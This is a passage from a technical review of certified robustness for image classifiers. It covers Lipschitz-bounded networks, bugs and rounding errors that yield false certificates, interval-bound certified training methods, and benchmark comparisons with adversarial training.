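| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.39% | 69.05% |
| GloRo | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.00% | 37.53% |
| SortNet, no dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.50% | 41.78% |

SortNet's gain is partly due to the choice of baseline. It had already reached 39.72% with dropout and only real images, so generated data improved its best result by about two points.

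These gains are much smaller than real images would probably bring. Adding a million images to 50,000 makes the dataset 21 times larger, or about 4.4 doublings. At five points per doubling, certified accuracy would rise by about 22 points. With generated images, Altstidl and colleagues saw gains of three to five points and little further improvement beyond a million images, regardless of model size. They contrast this with adversarial training, where larger models keep benefiting from more generated data. The gains may be small because a generator trained on the same 50,000 images can add only limited information about the classes. Prach and Lampert also found that gains diminish if the network doesn't grow with the data.

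LipNeXt gained more from generated images, which raised the certified accuracy of its 256-million-parameter network by 6.0 points at radius 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. Its generated images came from earlier work that had filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images. Information from outside CIFAR-10 may therefore explain some of the larger gain, although the networks and training methods also differ.

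The choice of orthogonal layer makes little difference when networks are trained with generated data. A network with Cayley layers, introduced in 2021, scores within 0.6 points of BRONet at every radius when both have 68 million parameters. The original Cayley network scored 16 points lower at 36/255, so most of the progress since then seems to come from larger networks, better training and more data.

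Enlarging LipNeXt improved clean accuracy more than certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. Without generated data, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy from 45.9% to 43.3%, a drop that Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. With generated data, increasing it from 256 to 512 million parameters added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy.

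On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 without training on generated images. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% with generated images and 37.6% without them. At radius 1, a separate LipNeXt model reached 22.4%, about eight points above the earlier LiResNet, which is a much larger gain than at the smaller radius.

### How a certificate can be false

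All these certified radii depend on a correct value for L. An estimate of L that is 10% too low makes the radius 11% too large.

Many implementations estimate each layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration. They start with a random vector and repeatedly multiply it by WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. The vector's component in the direction W stretches most grows fastest, so the vector gradually turns towards that direction. The estimate is the factor by which W stretches the vector, and it is too low until the less-stretched components become negligible.

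In *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025), Prach calculated how slowly power iteration can converge. The hard case is a matrix that stretches one direction by 1 and all the others by slightly less. In a space of about 65,000 dimensions, the other directions dominate the vector for many steps. For a network with 27 such layers, reducing the error in L to 10% takes at least 1,000 steps per layer, and reducing it to 1% takes about 10,000. Many implementations use far fewer. Prach constructed these matrices rather than finding them in published networks, but suspects that training makes them likely, because training that relies on the estimate can exploit its errors.

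Gram iteration avoids this danger because its estimates approach the constant from above. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) developed a fast version for convolutions. The method replaces W by WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the largest singular value, and undoes the repeated squaring by taking the 2ⁿ-th root. If the singular values are 1 and 0.9, the bound is 1.345 at the start, 1.134 after one repetition and 1.011 after three. Even in Prach's hard case, 12 repetitions would bring the bound within about 0.14% of the true constant. But each repetition multiplies whole matrices, so it takes far more computation than a step of power iteration.

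Programming errors can do more damage than slow convergence. GloRo's original code reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.58, despite adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. Tobler and colleagues traced the fault to a safeguard against division by zero. After each step, power iteration divides its vector by the vector's length to restore it to length 1, but the code first added 10⁻⁹ to that length. If a layer's weights are tiny, the true length can be much smaller than 10⁻⁹, so the division leaves the vector too short and the estimate too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned a constant of about 0.0000094. Tobler and colleagues made the error very large by repeatedly halving one layer's weights.

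They found two more faults. If several classes tied for the highest score, the code excluded all of them when finding the highest competing score. An input with all its scores equal lies exactly on a class boundary, yet the code certified it at every radius, and an attacker could find such inputs by gradient descent. With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero, so the code certified every input at every radius.

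Tobler and colleagues reported the two programming bugs to GloRo's developers, but their paper mentions no repair to the original code. They wrote a new certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved it correct in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. On normally trained networks, the old code was almost right. It certified 95.76% of MNIST predictions and 46.42% of CIFAR-10 predictions, compared with 95.74% and 46.12% for the new certifier. The bugs therefore matter most when someone else supplies the network. Computing the CIFAR-10 network's constants with exact arithmetic took 19 hours, but each prediction then took only about 8 milliseconds to certify.

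Even this certifier assumes that the network computes without rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the Lipschitz bound is not conservative enough to absorb the rounding error. For normally trained networks in standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, the false certificates Murray found were at tiny radii, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, a PGD search over ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexample to any certificate on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

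An attacker who controls the weights can exploit rounding to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then subtracted its effect in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and they do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the original values. The altered network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued).

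Murray addresses this by calculating how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball and requiring that much extra margin. The new check rejected every certificate for which the search had found a counterexample. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network in higher precision recovered most of the loss.

Coarser arithmetic makes the problem worse. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for the normally trained networks at radii of up to 0.009. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, another 16-bit format that rounds eight times more coarsely. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant of such a network is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as on the final certification step.

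## Training on interval bounds

Most certified training for ℓ∞ balls uses an ordinary ReLU network, without the special layers that a built-in Lipschitz bound requires. For each training image, interval bound propagation (IBP) computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value over the whole ball, and the loss uses the worst scores those bounds allow. Gowal et al. and Mirman et al. introduced IBP as a training method in 2018.

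### Intervals through a two-layer network

Take an image with two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and a radius of 0.1. In the ball, x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5]. The first layer has two neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The second layer gives the correct class a score of a + 0.1 and the only other class a score of b. For the original image, a = 0.2 and b = 0, so the margin is 0.3.

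IBP passes the centre of each interval through the weights as usual, and passes the half-widths through the absolute values of the weights. So x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.2 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives [0, 0.4]. x₁ + x₂ − 1 has centre 0 and half-width 0.2, which gives [−0.2, 0.2]. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so IBP only needs to apply it to the endpoints. This puts a in [0, 0.4] and b in [0, 0.2]. The correct class scores at least 0.1 and the rival at most 0.2, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.1 and IBP cannot certify the image.

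The network is in fact robust here, because the margin never falls below 0.1. IBP combines a = 0, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with b = 0.2, which requires x₁ = 0.7, as if one image could produce both. At radius 0.05, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.1, which is enough to certify robustness.

IBP is appealing because it is fast. Mao and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. However, the error in the bounds grows exponentially with network depth, so training usually starts with a perturbation radius of zero and raises it gradually.

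### Unstable neurons

Intervals don't capture how neurons depend on one another, as in the earlier example of 100x − 100x. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is also always 0, but IBP gives the interval [−1, 1].

Tighter methods keep a linear formula for each neuron, so that matching terms can cancel. If x lies in [1, 3], the neuron is on throughout, ReLU(x) is just x, and the difference comes out as exactly 0. (IBP would give [−2, 2].) If x lies in [−1, 1], the neuron is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. Such a neuron is called unstable, and no single line matches ReLU over its range. DeepZ, one of these linear methods, encloses it between two parallel lines:

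0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

With these lines, the difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is half as wide as the interval result but still not exact.

Branch and bound can remove the remaining error by treating x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately, since the difference is exactly 0 in each case. But k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so a network with many of them can take far too long to verify.

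### Between the attack and the bound

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In the example above, the strongest possible attack reaches a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, while the interval bound of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.744. In general, writing A for the loss at an attacked image and B for the loss computed from interval bounds,

A ≤ worst-case loss ≤ B.

PGD adversarial training minimises A, and pure IBP training minimises B. The more successful recent methods for ReLU networks use something in between.

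Müller and colleagues' *Certified Training* (2022) proposed SABR, which runs an attack and then computes interval bounds over a small box that contains the attacked image and stays inside the ball. The box's radius is λε, so λ = 0 gives A and λ = 1 gives B. If λ = 0.5 and the attack in the example finds x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the box has radius 0.05 and centre (0.6, 0.45), the bound on the margin is 0, and the loss is 0.693. This loss can be lower than the worst-case loss, because the worst image may lie outside the box.

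TAPS splits the network in two, passing intervals through the first layers and then running PGD inside the resulting box to search for the worst input to the remaining layers. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that much simpler mixtures work at least as well. Two of their losses are

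MTL-IBP: (1 − α)·A + α·B

Exp-IBP: A^(1−α) · B^α

Both losses equal A at α = 0 and B at α = 1, but in between, a very large B raises the MTL-IBP loss much more than the Exp-IBP loss. If A = 0.5, B = 100 and α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 10.45 and the Exp-IBP loss is 0.85. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger α for a similar effect. De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if changing one parameter moves it continuously from A to B, and they argue that this property matters more than the exact formula. As evidence, they report that SABR achieved similar results to their own losses once they had tuned it as carefully.

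On CIFAR-10, the networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss came from training losses that were above a branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss at radius 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The best α was therefore not the one that brought the training loss closest to the estimated worst case.

Whether the verifier can handle the trained network is a more useful guide. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers of increasing strength. The second verifier uses intervals until the last step, where it uses linear bounds.

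| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, intervals | Certified, linear bounds | Certified, branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy under branch and bound, although intervals certify almost none of its predictions. Its α, the weight on the interval loss, was only 0.01. A weight this small leaves the intervals very loose but still makes the network practical to verify with a strong verifier, which PGD training alone does not do. At 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, the best α was 0.5.

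### The paradox of certified training

Training on tighter bounds usually gives worse certified networks, even though tighter bounds certify more images for a given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.3 with each of five kinds of bound, using the same kind for training and certification. They scored each kind's tightness by how much it could certify, over a range of radii, on one ordinarily trained network.

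| Bounds | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox uses exact linear formulas for stable neurons and intervals for unstable ones, so on any given network it certifies every image that IBP certifies. If training always found the best weights, hBox could not do worse than IBP. Its worse result must therefore come from the optimisation, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes.

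One problem is that a bound can jump as the weights change. Take ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is a trainable weight. While w is below 1, both neurons are unstable, and hBox's lower bound is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the neurons become stable, the terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Gradient descent that starts at w = 0.9 and tries to raise the bound will lower w, because the bound rises as w falls and the gradient does not reflect the jump at w = 1. The IBP bound stays at −2 from w = 1 onwards, so it is looser but has no jump. CROWN's bound also has jumps, because CROWN switches between two lower lines for an unstable neuron, depending on which gives the smaller enclosed area.

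The other cause is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, IBP's output bounds are piecewise linear in δ. For DeepZ and CROWN, the bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, whose degree can multiply from layer to layer. With three weight layers of 100 neurons each, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000. Such functions can have many poor local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

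Comparing the five kinds of bound gives only weak evidence for this explanation, because they differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues tested it more directly by deliberately loosening IBP bounds. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, and others used a smaller amount that jumped as the bounds changed. Certified accuracy was 80.0% with the fixed amount. With very frequent jumps, it averaged 57.0% and varied widely between runs, even though the bounds were tighter. With infrequent jumps, it was 81.8%, so a few discontinuities did no harm and the extra tightness may have helped slightly.

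### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and poor local optima are the problem, one can average them away. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights θ by its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + z), where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Averaging turns a jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow. For any loss that doesn't grow too fast, the smoothed version is provably continuous and differentiable, with less sharp local optima. If σ is too large, though, smoothing also flattens the optima that training is meant to find.

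Computing the exact average takes too much computation, so two methods were used to approximate it. PGPE evaluates the loss at many pairs θ + z and θ − z and estimates the slope from the differences, without using gradients. RGS averages the gradients at two noisy copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. RGS has a theoretical weakness where the loss jumps, because the gradients on either side do not include the jump.

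The ranking of the bounds changed with PGPE. The table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer network, with branch and bound as the verifier in every case. DeepPoly is mathematically the same as CROWN.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary training | DeepPoly, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
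| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

Under PGPE, the tighter bounds do better in every row, which supports the optimisation explanation. However, ordinary IBP training has the highest certified accuracy overall at the two larger radii. The comparison between ordinary training and PGPE is not quite fair, since the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks.

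RGS scales further. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, DeepPoly with RGS certified 59.34% at 2/255, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP. The standard seven-layer network has about 17 million parameters, and training it on DeepPoly bounds required too much compute. MTL-IBP certified 64.41% on that network, about five points more than DeepPoly with RGS on the smaller one, so for now the larger network gives better results despite its looser bounds.

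### Effects on the network

Interval bounds are tight only for certain networks, so training on them restricts what the network can compute. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true half-widths of the outputs depend on |W₂W₁|, while IBP computes them from |W₂|·|W₁|. These are equal only if no input reaches an output through paths of opposite sign. Suppose the first layer makes two copies of x and the second adds them with weights 3 and −1. The output is 2x, but IBP adds the absolute weights and gets the width for 4x, which is twice the true width.

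*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) defines propagation tightness as the true width divided by the IBP width. The definition treats each ReLU as locally linear. Tightness is 0.5 in this example, and its maximum is 1. IBP training increases tightness by discouraging paths that cancel, which strongly regularises the network. Tight bounds also require wide layers, because reducing the number of dimensions is inherently imprecise.

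Mao and colleagues found that strong regularisation does not in itself improve certified accuracy. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with lower propagation tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, tightness was much higher for all methods and no longer predicted which would do best. Some regularisation seems necessary at these radii, and reducing it carelessly lowers certified accuracy.

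Certified training also leaves few unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues estimated their share by sampling 50 noisy copies of each image and counting the neurons that switched on or off. Sampling can miss some unstable neurons, so it gives a lower limit, and interval bounds give an upper limit. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share was between 0.97% and 1.26% for IBP training and between 1.53% and 3.42% for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP's wider range is consistent with the verifier table, where interval bounds were nearly useless for that network.

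These counts also reflect the shape of the loss surface. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and an unstable neuron usually means that a border between two pieces crosses the ball. A surface with many such borders is fragmented, which makes both gradient attacks and branch and bound harder. Ordinary training produced the most fragmented surfaces, adversarial training reduced fragmentation considerably, and certified training reduced it further. On MNIST at radius 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a strong variant of adversarial training.

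Switching a neuron off makes it stable and reduces its interval to a single point, but a network with too many inactive neurons wastes capacity. Results on MNIST give mixed support to researchers' suspicion that this explained IBP's low accuracy. At radius 0.1, networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had even more inactive neurons than those trained with IBP, yet were more accurate. At radius 0.3, they had fewer inactive neurons than the IBP networks.

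Training on interval bounds greatly reduces clean accuracy on datasets harder than MNIST. With the standard seven-layer network, ordinary training reached 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and PGD training at 2/255 reached 88.67%, compared with 78.82% for MTL-IBP and 67.49% for IBP. At 8/255, PGD training reached 78.71%, MTL-IBP 54.28% and IBP 48.51%. The combined losses recover part of the clean accuracy that IBP loses, but at 8/255 they hardly improve certified accuracy, which was 35.41% for MTL-IBP and 35.28% for IBP.

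The methods also succeed and fail on largely the same images. At 8/255, none of six certified training methods gave a certificate for 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and all six gave one for 2,268. If the methods had failed independently, these numbers would have been about 766 and 18. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder. The shared architecture and reliance on intervals may also contribute, although on MNIST the overlap persisted between networks of different sizes.

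### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are accurate but almost impossible to certify, so two papers from 2026 use them as teachers for distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another. In both papers, the teacher is a PGD-trained network with the same architecture as the student.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the neuron values just before the final layer. Its method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP. CC-IBP mixes attacked scores and score bounds in a proportion α before computing the loss. CC-Dist also mixes the student's features at the attacked image with their interval bounds, in the same proportion, and penalizes the squared distance between this mixture and the teacher's features at the clean image.

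Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α)·D(teacher at x, student at x′) + α·B,

where x′ is the attacked image and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, whereas this term has a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the ideal gap between the student's scores is ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds.

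The table pairs each method with a similar one that has no teacher. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83% | 63.51% | 54.13% | 34.89% | 41.31% | 26.45% |
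| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

A teacher helps only a little. CC-Dist gains between one and three points of clean accuracy and about one point of certified accuracy at the smaller radii. At 8/255, its gain in certified accuracy is within the variation between runs. AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist throughout, but lower clean accuracy.

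Melis and colleagues also ran both methods with the same teacher and settings, and the difference was much larger. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. But CC-Dist averaged 64.43% in De Palma's experiments, so most of AD-CERT's 5.4-point lead probably reflects conditions that did not suit CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues say the most important shared settings matched the original ones, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. They saw a similar trend with other teachers, so CC-Dist may depend more than AD-CERT on having the right one.

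The teacher has to be robust, and the student has to be trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval term and had a student match the teacher on clean images only, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. De Palma found that teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

De Palma's experiments also give a better estimate of how many of an adversarially trained network's predictions a verifier can prove, because they used the first 500 test images, while Mao and colleagues used only ten. Branch and bound certified 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and none for the one at 8/255, which agrees with the "approximately zero" that Mao and colleagues inferred. For the TinyImageNet teacher at 1/255, it certified 17.4%, whereas Mao and colleagues reported approximately zero for their own PGD-trained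 network in that setting. For very small radii, PGD training alone may therefore produce more certifiable networks than the ten-image trials suggest.

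## Certified and adversarial training under the same attacks

Until 2023, the best-known papers on certified training did not compare their networks directly with adversarially trained ones. Researchers competed on certified accuracy, while most practitioners kept using adversarial training. Several studies have since run strong attacks on both kinds of network. Adversarially trained networks usually withstand these attacks better, but networks with certified training have done better on MNIST and at large perturbation radii on CIFAR-10.

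### The 2023 comparison

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, trained networks with four certified methods and attacked them with a more thorough version of AutoAttack. The methods were IBP; FAST-IBP, a quicker variant; CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds to IBP's intervals; and COAP, which trains on DeepZ bounds, the tightest of the four. They also trained networks adversarially, using ten attack steps. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

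| Norm and radius | Adversarial training | COAP | FAST-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 52.4% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 49.4% | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| ℓ2, 9/255 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 33.9% |
| ℓ2, 18/255 | 75.4% | 68.4% | 23.7% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 15.1% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% | 10.0% |

Adversarial training had the highest accuracy under attack in every row except ℓ∞ radius 8/255, where FAST-IBP was 2.3 points ahead. It also had the highest clean accuracy in every row, leading the best certified method by about 40 points at ℓ2 radius 72/255. On TinyImageNet, it led by up to 35 points on clean images and up to 20 points under attack.

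On MNIST, the better method depended on the norm. Under ℓ∞ attacks, FAST-IBP had higher accuracy than adversarial training at every radius, and its lead grew from 0.4 percentage points at radius 0.1 to 21.7 at radius 0.4, where adversarial training had 67.9% accuracy. Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training was ahead again, with 95.2% accuracy against COAP's 80.7% at radius 1.

The ℓ2 results also reverse the paradox of certified training, because the tightest bounds gave the best certified networks. A likely reason is that intervals fit an ℓ2 ball badly. Mao and colleagues point out that an interval method must enclose the ball in a box. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the smallest box are about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far from the center as the ball's surface.

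Training conditions differed between the methods. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training ran for 150 epochs, COAP for 60 and IBP for 2,000, with different optimisers. De Palma and colleagues, in their study of certified training for empirical robustness, criticise these inconsistencies and consider the adversarial baseline weak. Its 30.2% at 8/255 is well below the 37.76% they measured for a single-step method on another small network. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the baseline scored 90.5%, whereas Mao and colleagues measured 93.83% for PGD training. A stronger baseline would probably have eliminated FAST-IBP's lead on CIFAR-10 and most of its lead on MNIST at 0.3. It would have widened the gap in the rows where adversarial training already led.

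### Radius, shape and class separation

De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for what widens the gap, using COAP to represent certified training. They used CIFAR-10 and an artificial ten-dimensional problem whose two classes lie on concentric spheres. The class separation is the distance between the spheres. If the perturbation radius is less than half this distance, a third sphere midway between them is a perfectly robust class boundary.

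In the ℓ2 norm, the gap grew steadily with the radius on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, COAP trailed by 1.6 points at 9/255 and by 24.4 points at 72/255. The ℓ∞ gaps in the table are less regular. COAP trailed by 4.9 points at 2/255, 10.3 at 4/255 and 7.7 at 8/255. The gap must eventually narrow, because a network that always gives the same answer still scores 10%.

To vary the shape of the perturbation set, they replaced the ball with a few straight lines through each image, in random perpendicular directions, each extending a distance ε either way. The more lines, the more closely one of them is likely to point towards the nearest class boundary. In ten dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a single random line and that direction is typically about 0.3. A search along so few lines can find the exact worst case, so these results don't depend on the strength of an attack.

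As De Bartolomeis and colleagues added lines, COAP fell further behind adversarial training. On the spheres, the gap reached 25 points on clean data and 45 points on perturbed data. On CIFAR-10, it reached 15 points on clean data and 5 points on perturbed data. They conclude that certified training suffers most when perturbations can point straight at the class boundary. But each extra line also makes the perturbation set larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the perturbations' direction from the effect of the set's size.

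Moving the spheres closer together at a fixed radius had a similar effect, with gaps of up to 30 points on clean data and 35 under attack. This is expected of a method that overestimates how far perturbations can reach.

The sphere experiments also show that the task itself doesn't explain all of COAP's errors. With a separation of 20 and a perturbation radius of 5, the sphere midway between the classes is 10 away from every data point, twice as far as any perturbation can reach, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training used the same small network as COAP and came up to 45 points closer to perfect robustness, so the gap must come from training on the bounds.

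All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons during training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that the resulting loose bounds extend across the class boundary, so that the network is trained to resist perturbations that can't occur. They acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, because nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed.

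### CTBench on CIFAR-10

CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues (ICML 2025), is a better-controlled comparison. Mao and colleagues used the same seven-layer network and code for every method and tuned each one carefully. The table includes two adversarial methods, PGD and the stronger EDAC, and six certified ones, including STAPS, which combines SABR and TAPS.

| Training | 2/255: clean | Attacked | Certified | 8/255: clean | Attacked | Certified |
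|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈0% | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈0% |
| EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | ≈0% | 78.95% | 42.48% | ≈0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 64.21% | 51.49% | 35.54% | 35.11% |
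| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

Mao and colleagues used slightly different attacks on the two groups. They ran AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and combined PGD with the verifier's own search for counterexamples on the certified ones. They judge the two methods about equally strong, with the second slightly stronger on certified networks, so the difference should distort the comparison very little.

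At 2/255, PGD training is 4.7 points ahead of MTL-IBP, the best certified method. In the 2023 comparison, the best results at this radius were 62.2% for adversarial training and 57.3% for certified training, a gap of 4.9 points. Both results are about ten points higher in CTBench, but the gap has hardly changed. A weakness in AutoAttack is unlikely to explain the gap. For the PGD network to be no more robust than the MTL-IBP network, AutoAttack would have to have missed adversarial examples for at least 472 of the 10,000 test images.

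At 8/255, SABR beats PGD by 0.18 points, or 18 images, and EDAC beats both by more than six points. SABR's result shows that certified training can match a standard form of adversarial training, but not that it produces a more robust network. SABR's certified accuracy is 35.34%, so its true robust accuracy could still be below the PGD network's.

These two networks have almost the same accuracy under attack. The PGD network classifies 78.71% of clean images correctly, and 46% of those remain correct under attack. The SABR network classifies only 52.71% of clean images correctly, but 69% of those remain correct. Training on interval bounds therefore greatly reduces how many clean images the network classifies correctly, but makes those classifications much more likely to withstand the attack.

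On other datasets, certified training compares better with adversarial training on easy tasks than on hard ones. On MNIST at radius 0.3, TAPS has an attacked accuracy of 94.66%, between PGD's 93.83% and EDAC's 95.02%. The TAPS network's certified accuracy of 93.95% is higher than the PGD network's attacked accuracy, which proves that the TAPS network is more robust, though the proven margin is only 12 images. On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, PGD training reaches an attacked accuracy of 33.16%, compared with 28.49% for the best certified method.

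### Certified accuracy as a predictor of attacked accuracy

If certified accuracy predicts attacked accuracy, it should put these methods in the same order. The rank correlations below are an original calculation from Mao and colleagues' figures, not a result they published. They use Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n methods without ties, it equals

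1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Among the six certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP has the same rank on both measures, IBP's ranks differ by 2, and those of the other four differ by 1. So Σd² = 8, and the coefficient is 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77.

| Dataset and radius | Six certified methods | With PGD and EDAC added |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
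| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.00 | −0.16 |

Among certified methods, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack give the same ranking at the smaller radii. The rankings had little room to differ, because the two accuracies are lower and upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and they are close together for these networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they are never more than 3.3 points apart, whereas certified accuracy varies by 8.4 points between methods.

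The correlation is weaker at 8/255 mostly because five of the six networks have nearly the same certified accuracy, between 35.11% and 35.41%. CROWN-IBP is clearly last. The bounds are consistent with the other five having the same true robust accuracy, for instance 35.45%, and retraining with a different random seed could easily reorder them.

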